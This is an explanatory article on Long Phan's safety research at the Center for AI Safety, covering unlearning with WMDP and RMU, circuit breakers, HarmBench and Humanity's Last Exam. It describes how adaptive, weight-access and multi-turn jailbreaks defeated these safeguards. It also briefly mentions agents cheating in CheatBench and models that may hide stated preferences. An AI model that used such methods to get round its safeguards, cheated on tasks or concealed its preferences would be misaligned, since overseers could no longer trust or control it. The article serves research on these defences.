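# Long Phan's work at the Center for AI Safety on unlearning, circuit breakers and Humanity's Last Exam

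## Long Phan's career and the research programme of the Center for AI Safety

Long Phan (Phan Nguyen Hoang Long) is a Vietnamese research engineer at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US organisation that studies large-scale risks of artificial intelligence. He has worked there since March 2023, mostly on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. He and his colleagues have tried to stop these models from helping people build weapons or attack computer networks, and to measure what the models know and how they behave. His most prominent project is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions for testing AI.

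### Career and early models

Phan moved to the United States in 2015, after secondary school in Ho Chi Minh City, and began a degree in electrical engineering at Case Western Reserve University. After his first year he interned on KiKi, a virtual assistant from the Vietnamese company Zalo, then switched to computer science. In *Meet the Vietnamese engineer shaping AI’s toughest test for Elon Musk’s vision*, a VnExpress profile, Khanh Linh (2025) adds that he spent two years reading papers from leading labs every day and re-running their code. He joined the research group VietAI in June 2021, according to The Org's career page *Long Phan*. He also volunteered at the US National Cancer Institute and interned at Samsung in late 2021 and at Twitter in the summer of 2022, the year he graduated.

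His early papers are about text-to-text transformers. A transformer is a neural network that computes how each word in a passage relates to the others. In the text-to-text version, the input and output of every task are text, such as an article and its summary or a sentence and the name of its category, so one network can learn many tasks. Its makers first pretrain it, typically by having it fill in missing stretches of ordinary text, which requires no hand labelling. They then train it on a smaller set of examples of the task they care about.

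Phan and his co-authors applied this recipe to specialised kinds of text. SciFive was their model for biomedical literature. They trained CoTexT (2021) on large collections of computer code, some of it paired with English descriptions, and it achieved the best results of its time on tasks such as summarising code in six programming languages. ViT5 (2022), trained on a large body of Vietnamese text, set a new best result for summarising Vietnamese but only matched earlier models at picking out names of people and places. They trained ViPubmedT5 (2023) on 20 million biomedical abstracts machine-translated from English into Vietnamese. The abstracts of the papers on the last three models are on the ACL Anthology's author page *Long Phan*.

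Much of the safety work uses the same training methods to remove a body of knowledge or a habit from a finished model. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. Activations, or representations, are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with known answers or grading rules, that researchers use to compare models.

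### What CAIS works on, and Phan's part in it

Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, studies dangers such as bioweapons and large-scale cyberattacks, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. CAIS also provides other researchers with computing power, funding and teaching materials, according to its *Work overview*. *CAIS AI Safety Research* states that the center does not pursue research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general.

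Phan's papers fall roughly into two lines of work, the first of which concerns safeguards inside the model. He is second author, after Andy Zou, on both Representation Engineering (2023), about reading and steering a model's activations, and the circuit breakers paper (2024), about interrupting harmful output from within the model. He is tenth of more than fifty authors on WMDP (2024), which pairs a test of hazardous knowledge with an unlearning method, and third of fifteen on Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR (2024), a method for making safeguards survive fine-tuning.

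Phan's other line of research is measurement. He is second of twelve authors on HarmBench (2024), a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) has a very long author list that begins with four starred names, and his is the first. He also leads two papers from 2026. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* is about political bias that appears only as inconsistencies between answers. CheatBench gives AI agents hard assignments along with chances to cheat, such as finding hidden answers or copying another agent's submission, and counts how often they try.

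The record of Phan's personal views is thin, and most of it comes from two VnExpress profiles. In the first, Khanh Linh quotes him as saying that HLE "will influence AI safety policies and competition among tech companies", and reports that he sees it as a critical benchmark before AI can be trusted with advanced roles in research and engineering. A year later he told Khanh Linh and Minh Nga (2026), in *Vietnamese engineer co-leads Nature paper introducing Humanity's Last Exam for AI*, that the exam gives policymakers a shared reference point for discussing risks and regulation. He also said he plans to stay in AI safety, which he expects to be decisive for the technology's effect on society. These general remarks do not commit him to any particular law or forecast of catastrophe, and it would be a mistake to attribute the stronger opinions in his co-authored papers to him personally.

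### Safetywashing: when is research about safety?

The CAIS rule is hard to apply without a way to tell safety from general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure the difference in *Safetywashing*. Phan is fifth of the twelve authors on the preprint and sixth in the conference version's reordered list. According to the paper's note on contributions, he was one of four research engineers who supported the project, Richard Ren and Steven Basart did most of the engineering, and Hendrycks supplied the idea.

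The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Ren and colleagues rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, which gives a matrix B. They then use principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. The score of model *i* is

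Capabilities Score*ᵢ* = (B · PC₁)*ᵢ*

This is a weighted sum of a model's test results, with more weight on the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones. Among the 26 chat models in the study, this sum accounts for 70.8% of the variation across all twelve tests. A model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others.

Next, they run the same models on a safety benchmark, score them so that higher means safer, and compute the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This correlation compares only how the two scores rank the models. A value of 100% means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the ability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations under 40% as low.

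| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Even treatment of social groups | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
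| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capabilities. A company can raise its score on those by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. In one of its examples, Google DeepMind reported a version of the bias test BBQ as a safety metric, though that version has a 76.8% correlation with capabilities.

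The clearest case is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which splits into two parts. If *p* is the share of answers that are right when the model's confidence is *c*, then

Brier score = E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy, so a more accurate model gets a better Brier score even if it is no better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while the square root of the first term alone correlated at 20.1%.

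The WMDP figure has to be read differently because the scoring counts each correct answer about hazardous biology as unsafe, so a knowledgeable model will score badly. The strongly negative figure shows that the hazard grows with ability, not that WMDP measures something other than knowledge.

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should not work on problems that larger models will solve anyway. In a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they limit this claim to benchmarks that researchers try to optimise and exclude "diagnostic" ones, which test whether models have reached some threshold of ability. CAIS needs this exemption to justify its work on HLE, which it classifies as a capability benchmark.

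A commenter on the post raised the main objection, which is that the correlations depend on which models companies built and which of those the researchers picked. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two can rise together without either causing the other. If developers began to remove weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation would turn positive even though its questions had not changed. Anyone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by adding more models with safety training to the sample.

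One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this in reply. The author wrote that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, but that they are a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist, and work best among models made with similar techniques. Later evidence suggests that such correlations can change in practice. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test of whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. One of its metrics, the share of harmless records that a model correctly identifies as harmless, had a correlation of 0.85 with a standard knowledge test across their first nine models, but 0.16 across twenty. Ren and colleagues had 26 models, so their larger correlations are probably not flukes of a small sample. But all of their models date from 2024 or earlier,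 so a list of "real" safety problems based on them would need to be remeasured regularly.

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and ability also does not by itself justify working on something else. The post concedes that a benchmark may track ability because it measures the safety property badly. In that case, scores improve with scale while the safety problem remains.

### Utility Engineering: do models have values?

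The sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI evaluations measure what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it knows. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), on which Phan is seventh of eleven authors, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues examined whether such tendencies form a system of values. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

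They then fitted a utility to each outcome: an average value μ with some random spread σ around it. Under this model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model's choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict them well. In fact the fit improved as models became more capable, and the largest ones produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge with scale, and that some are alarming. By their calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

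Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries using a rating scale. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option. When it had one, the model chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all eleven countries came out equal. This is a serious problem for the claim about lives, though not quite a refutation. The original design left some room for indifference, because a model with no preference tends to answer "A" whichever order the options are in, and averaging over both orders turns that into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues had also warned that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked directly. The experiment does not show whether the neutral answers reflect real indifference or a trained reply to a sensitive question.

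Mazeika and colleagues tried seven languages, typing errors, different phrasings and different labels for the options, and the utilities hardly changed. Changing the task around the question has a larger effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the relative sizes of the utilities varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The rankings were least stable in areas such as human life, animal welfare and the model's own survival. In a separate test of how one of the models ranked countries, changing the task produced significant shifts in 37% of comparisons,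 against 10% for paraphrasing. The general finding of coherence therefore holds up reasonably well, but there is little reason to trust any particular exchange rate between lives.

All of these experiments rely on models' stated preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) contrasts itself with Utility Engineering on this point and studies the choices models make between real tasks. Mazeika and colleagues took a step in that direction by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

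## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a trained model? WMDP and RMU

Utility Engineering infers a model's values from its answers. In earlier work at CAIS, Phan and his colleagues looked for concepts such as honesty in a model's internal activations. The method they later used to remove dangerous knowledge developed from that research.

### Finding a concept in the activations

At each layer of a language model, the activations for one word form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues look for a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept. Phan is one of five authors who share equal credit after Zou.

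To find the direction for honesty, they gave a model the same true statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and recorded the activations each time. Subtracting one set of activations from the other mostly cancels the content of the statement and leaves mainly the effect of the instruction. They then ran principal component analysis, which *Safetywashing* also uses for its capabilities score, on these differences. The first component is the "reading vector" *v*. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

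If *R* stands for the activations on some new text, they read and steer the concept like this:

Reading: score = *R* · *v*

Steering: *R*′ = *R* ± *a v*

A high score means the activations lie far along the honesty direction. Adding a multiple of the vector while the model writes pushes its output towards honesty, and subtracting it pushes the output away from honesty. In one demonstration, subtracting it led a model to say that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

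On held-out examples, the vector distinguished honest runs from dishonest ones with over 90% accuracy. For a harder test, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, Zou and colleagues recomputed the direction for each question from a pair of contrasting prompts. This raised the score of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-Chat from 35.9% to 54.0% but took more than three times as much computation.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the model had an internal grasp of the truth and was being dishonest. "Dishonest" is a strong word, because a model trained on human text has seen both the misconception and its correction, and may repeat whichever is more common until something pushes it the other way. In an experiment on utility, the direction that classified scenarios most accurately had almost no effect on the model's behaviour when the researchers added it, so an accurate reading does not guarantee control.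 Their detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" even in harmless output, so it may track associations more than intent.

### A public test of hazardous knowledge

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model requires a way to measure it. In early 2024, the main tests were private to AI companies, so outside researchers could not use them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open alternative, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Phan is one of five people listed as third co-authors. The benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. It cost more than $200,000 to develop.

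The "P" in WMDP stands for "proxy" because an open test of weapons knowledge could easily become a handbook. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how a language model might help an attacker at each stage of preparing an attack. They then wrote questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, closely related topics or individual components of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

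The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. In biology and chemistry, two more experts reviewed each question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls. The team kept the 122 rejected biology questions private and used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous ones. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the proxy works, though it comes from a single model.

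Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a plan. They also address the common objection that equipment and materials hold back would-be attackers more than knowledge does. They reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken those barriers, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. The claim about automation and outsourcing is a forecast that the benchmark cannot test.

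### How RMU works

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one being trained, and two collections of text. The forget set contains hazardous material, either biology papers or passages about offensive hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set contains ordinary Wikipedia articles.

Li and colleagues pick one layer of the model, a random direction **u** of length 1 and a number *c*. Write *h*(*t*) for the activations at that layer on a token *t*, which is a word or part of a word. The forget loss is small when hazardous text produces activations close to *c***u**:

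*L*_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖*h*_new(*t*) − *c***u**‖²

The retain loss is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as in the frozen copy:

*L*_retain = average over ordinary tokens of ‖*h*_new(*t*) − *h*_frozen(*t*)‖²

Training adjusts the weights to make the total as small as possible, with a weight α that sets how much the ordinary text counts:

*L* = *L*_forget + α · *L*_retain

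Suppose, for simplicity, that activations had only two numbers. Let **u** = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token starts at (1, 2), so its loss is 5² + 6² = 61. Ordinary text has not moved yet, so the total loss is also 61. Suppose an update then moves the hazardous token to (5, 7), reducing its loss to 1² + 1² = 2, but also moves an ordinary token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1). The squared shift is 0.01. With α = 1,200, the value Li and colleagues chose for Zephyr-7B, this adds 12 and brings the total to 14. A shift of 0.3 would add 108 and bring the total to 110, which is higher than the original 61. Training therefore favours changes that affect hazardous text and almost nothing else.

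The length of the hazardous token's activations in this example also grows, from about 2.2 to 8.6. According to Li and colleagues, RMU works because of this increase, since later layers cannot process such large values. They found this out by revising their first version of the method, CUT, which pushed activations in a chosen direction. AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* described CUT as retraining models to behave like novices. Further experiments showed that a random direction worked just as well.

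RMU trains the model to garble its own processing of text about hazardous subjects, rather than finding and deleting individual facts. The training takes only a few hundred batches and changes only three layers.

### What it removes and what it costs

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models. They checked general knowledge with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a standard exam in 57 subjects. This table gives the results for Zephyr-7B. Every question has four options, so guessing would score 25% on each row.

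| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |

In both WMDP fields, the model lost more than 80% of its margin over guessing, while its overall MMLU score fell by one point. The three older methods in the comparison did much worse. The best of them cut the biology score only to 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

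However, the average does not show the heavy loss in neighbouring subjects. After RMU, the model scored close to chance on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, because general Wikipedia articles do not help the method distinguish ordinary virology from the dangerous kind. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

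The training material also overlaps somewhat with the test. RMU does not train on the WMDP questions, but its biology forget set consists of the papers from which experts wrote the biology questions. The 122 private questions are some reassurance, but a fall in the WMDP score may still overstate how much knowledge the model has lost across the whole field.

### Erased or hidden?

RMU is meant to protect against jailbreaks, which can get around a model's refusals but cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has. A company that serves a model through an interface, without giving users the weights, can apply RMU as the last step before users get access, even after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Li and colleagues suggest that vetted virologists and security researchers could use the original model, so that defenders keep a useful tool.

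"The WMDP Benchmark" offers two pieces of evidence that the dangerous knowledge is gone. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of RMU models could pick out the right WMDP answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated jailbreak broke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but failed against the RMU version even after 2,500. However, the jailbreak test used only one question from each field, so it is weak evidence of robustness.

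Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out what erasure would have to mean. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method has truly erased it, the weights afterwards should look the same whichever answer is correct. In symbols, with *Y* for the answer, θ for the original weights and *U*(θ) for the weights after unlearning,

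*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A model can fail this test even if it never gives the right answer, because the information may still be in the weights.

Three groups then tested whether unlearned knowledge could be recovered. Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods for hidden facts and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to about 64%, its level before unlearning. Changing only the input raised it to 54%. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) put eight unlearning methods through eleven tests, and every method had a WMDP biology score of at least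 36% in at least one test.

The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered because it counts lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning. Lucky guesses don't affect the conclusion from Łucki and colleagues' result, since the model regained everything it had known.

However, all three groups had access to the weights, and Li and colleagues designed RMU for models whose users do not. When Che and colleagues changed only the input, RMU's biology score rose from 26% to no more than 34%, compared with 57% when they could alter the model itself. Łucki and colleagues reached a higher score through inputs, 54%, although they used their access to the model to prepare those inputs. RMU therefore seems to make extraction harder for an ordinary user of a closed model, but nobody has established how much harder.

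Li and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. In their own experiment, further training restored a model's cybersecurity score, and they concluded that RMU "does not mitigate risks from open-source models". The only benefit they claim for open-weight models is that people cannot misuse them as released. But the later tests refute the paper's stronger claim that a jailbroken RMU model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

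### Filtering the training data instead

If unlearning only hides knowledge, developers could avoid teaching it in the first place. The central claim of *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is that filtering the pretraining data gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. This fits Deeb and Roger's definition, because a model that never saw a fact, or anything that implies it, has no trace of that fact for an attacker to uncover.

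Li and colleagues had considered filtering the pretraining data but preferred unlearning, partly because an attacker can restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. However, the attacker then has to supply that knowledge, and someone who has already collected the right material needs the model's help less than someone who only has to expose what is already in the model. It is harder to answer Li and colleagues' other objection, that most people who work with a model have no say in its pretraining and filtering cannot repair an existing model. Deeb and Roger add that filtering such huge datasets and then repeating pretraining is impractical.

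Filtering also requires separating useful virology from dangerous virology, which RMU did badly, and correcting a mistake means training again from the start. It also can't stop a user from pasting a document into the prompt. Filtering is still the better choice in principle for a developer about to train a new open-weight model, since the WMDP paper says RMU does not protect such models. Unlearning is more practical for a finished model behind an interface.

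### Unlearning in 2026

Newer methods have improved on RMU's scores. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lowered WMDP biology and cybersecurity scores more than RMU did, and lowered MMLU scores slightly less. The method in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) brought WMDP accuracy close to chance and lowered MMLU scores less than more aggressive techniques do.

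Some researchers now leave the weights unchanged. The technique in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model runs. It lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, and its MMLU score only from 58.90% to 58.05%. This is a slightly better trade-off than RMU achieved on the same model, but the technique can't protect open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the redirection out.

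These scores don't show whether the knowledge is gone, since RMU also did well on WMDP before the critics examined it. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a comparison of thirteen unlearning methods for AI agents, techniques that act only while the model runs may suppress its outputs but leave the underlying representation intact. *K-Bench* also says that methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that answers to test questions reveal whatever knowledge remains. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reviews the field and concludes, as the critics did in 2024, that people can often recover unlearned knowledge and that much of it may stay in the weights.

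### From textbook knowledge to laboratory problems

WMDP has also become less useful for measuring the strongest models. GPT-4 already scored 82.2% on its biology questions in 2024. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached the top score on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Of the three benchmarks it singled out, only the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) still left models room to improve.

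SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and CAIS released the VCT in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, they developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that the questions target knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find through a web search. The VCT tests whether a model can help someone whose experiment has failed, whereas WMDP mainly tests what it knows.

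At launch, several models outperformed most of the human experts. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* points out that the same ability could speed up research on preventing infectious disease or help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. AI Frontiers warns that public AI systems could turn amateurs into capable attackers. The VCT supports only part of that warning. Models can give expert-level advice on its written problems, but nobody in the test had to follow that advice in a laboratory.

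Models have improved since then. The tracker TakeOverBench listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in April 2026, and leading models now score far above expert virologists. Later in its testing, SecureBio found that an unreleased model beat every other model it had tried on the VCT. Refusals complicate such comparisons. On two of SecureBio's other biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions but did better than the unreleased model on the ones they answered.

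## Can harmful output be blocked inside the model? Circuit breakers and TAR

Phan and his colleagues have worked on two defences besides unlearning. Circuit breakers leave dangerous knowledge in the model but disrupt harmful output as the model produces it, and TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) protects a safeguard from being undone by fine-tuning. Much of the evidence about both comes from HarmBench, a benchmark that CAIS released a few months earlier.

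### HarmBench: measuring resistance to jailbreaks

By early 2024, researchers were testing automated jailbreaks in at least nine different ways, so nobody could tell which attacks or defences worked best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common test with 510 harmful behaviours, which the team wrote after studying the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. The behaviours fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm.

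The behaviours also differ in form, with 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that refer to an accompanying passage and 110 that refer to an image. The passages make the test more realistic, because a search engine can already answer many plain requests. One of the authors searched Google for twenty requests from each of three sets and found answers to about half of those from two older datasets, but to none of the twenty HarmBench requests with passages.

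To test a model *f*, an attack turns a behaviour *y* into *N* prompts. The model answers each prompt *xᵢ* with up to *T* tokens, and a classifier *c* marks the answer 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average:

ASR = (1/*N*) · Σ *c*(*f_T*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

If 3 of 20 answers are harmful, the success rate is 15%. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, counts any clear attempt regardless of the model's skill, so malicious code counts even if it doesn't work. The exception is copyrighted text, which the model must actually reproduce. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the answer length *T* at 512 tokens, because under older scoring methods length alone could change the success rate by up to 30%.

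They ran 18 attacks on 33 models and found that no attack worked well against every model, and no model held up well against all the attacks. Larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones from the same family. The team's own defence, R2D2, trained a model against one automated attack, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat. R2D2 helped much less against attacks that worked differently.

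### How circuit breakers work

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that this teaches the model to refuse without removing its ability to produce the harmful answer. If a prompt is unfamiliar enough not to trigger a refusal, the model answers it like any other. Training on known jailbreaks, as R2D2 does, still leaves the model vulnerable to new ones.

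Their alternative builds on Representation Engineering and RMU and acts on the model's activations. It uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers. A model such as Llama 3 would normally refuse the requests behind them, so the researchers delete the requests and keep only the answers, which puts the model into the internal state they want to disrupt. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals.

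Training starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one with a small number of added weights that can change. Write *h*_old and *h*_new for their activations on the same text. The rerouting loss measures whether the two still point in the same direction on harmful text:

*L*_reroute = max(0, cos(*h*_old, *h*_new)), where cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the original model had (3, 4) on a harmful sentence. The new model starts with the same values, so the cosine between the two models' activations is 1. If training moves the new model's activations to (5, 0), the cosine falls to 15/25 = 0.6. At (4, −3) it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so the two are at right angles. Moving further, to (−3, −4), would make the cosine −1, but the loss would stay at 0, so the loss does not push the activations past a right angle. Zou and colleagues also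 tried RMU's loss, with its fixed random direction, but could not get training to converge.

As in RMU, a retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text where they were:

*L*_retain = ‖*h*_old − *h*_new‖

The total changes over the course of training. At step *t* of *T*, with a constant α,

*L* = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) · *L*_reroute + α(*t*/2*T*) · *L*_retain

At the start of training, almost all the weight is on disrupting harmful text, but by the last step the two terms count equally. For example, with α = 10, a shift of 0.2 on harmless text adds 0.5 to the loss halfway through training and 1.0 at the end. So the model first learns to break off harmful answers, then increasingly repairs any damage to its other abilities. When the finished model starts a harmful answer, its output often turns into gibberish.

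### The case for circuit breakers

This table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first six rows are attack success rates on HarmBench, and the average covers all ten conditions that Zou and colleagues tested.

| Test | Refusal training only | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by another model (PAIR) | 18.7% | 7.5% |
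| Automatically optimised text (GCG) | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attack on the model's input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning tests | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The defence cut the average success rate of attacks by 90% and barely lowered the model's scores on standard tests of ability. In a separate test of AI agents, it reduced harmful actions by more than 80%, even when the researchers forced the model to begin the action.

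Zou and colleagues attribute the result to the defence acting on the model's internal states as it writes harmful text. An attacker can try any number of prompts, but any that works has to lead the model through those states, and a long answer gives the defence many chances to interrupt. A developer therefore has to list the kinds of output to block, not the attacks that might produce them. This is a good reason to expect circuit breakers to generalise better than R2D2, and in these tests they did.

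The developer still has to anticipate the harms. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the model resisted that category well and others less well, depending on how similar they were to it. The method's development also relied partly on known attacks, because the team chose its settings using jailbreaks from HarmBench's validation set.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of the defence, which is that refusals of harmless requests nearly tripled, although they remained fairly rare. Human testers in a later study found the model more frustrating than one would expect from that figure. They complained that a single gibberish reply ruined the rest of a conversation, and one wrote that the defence destroyed legitimate requests on any subject close to a forbidden one. Those testers were trying to get around the defence, so they ran into the problem far more often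 than an ordinary user would.

### Attacks designed for the defence

A more serious criticism is that the original tests used existing attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defence. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, improved one of the original attacks and raised its success rate to 100% on both Llama 3 (from 9.6%) and a Mistral model (from 15.7%).

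That attack requires access to the model's internals, and it also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had already called this type of attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic for closed models. Schwinn and Geisler's result therefore matters mainly for open-weight models. It also shows that the originally reported success rates for this attack were far too low, and that resisting a weak version of an attack is little evidence that a defense is robust.

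Human testers posed a more realistic threat, because they could only chat with the model. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that experienced testers succeeded on 51.7% of 240 HarmBench behaviours over several turns of conversation, while six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. The testers succeeded on 70.4% against Cygnet, a Gray Swan AI model that combines circuit breakers with other controls. Earlier text attacks had all scored 0% against Cygnet.

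This does not contradict Zou and colleagues, who had limited their claim to single-turn conversations. But real users hold longer conversations, and a defence that only works for one turn is not much use in a chatbot. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated figures directly, since up to three people could spend 30 minutes each on a behaviour. The testers succeeded less often against circuit breakers than against the other three defences in the study, where their success rates ranged from 70.4% to 87.9%.

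The strongest evidence against circuit breakers came a year later, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks on circuit breakers succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench. They wrongly class the method as training against known attacks, when its training data consists of harmful answers, but this does not affect the measurement. If the states behind harmful output were as unavoidable as Zou and colleagues argue, an adaptive attacker should not have succeeded every time.

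The co-authors have mostly responded by cooperating. They published their code and models and helped Schwinn and Geisler with the evaluation. Gray Swan, with which all ten authors except Phan were affiliated, let the human testers attack Cygnet. Li and colleagues thank Phan, Zou and Hendrycks, among others, for assistance and feedback.

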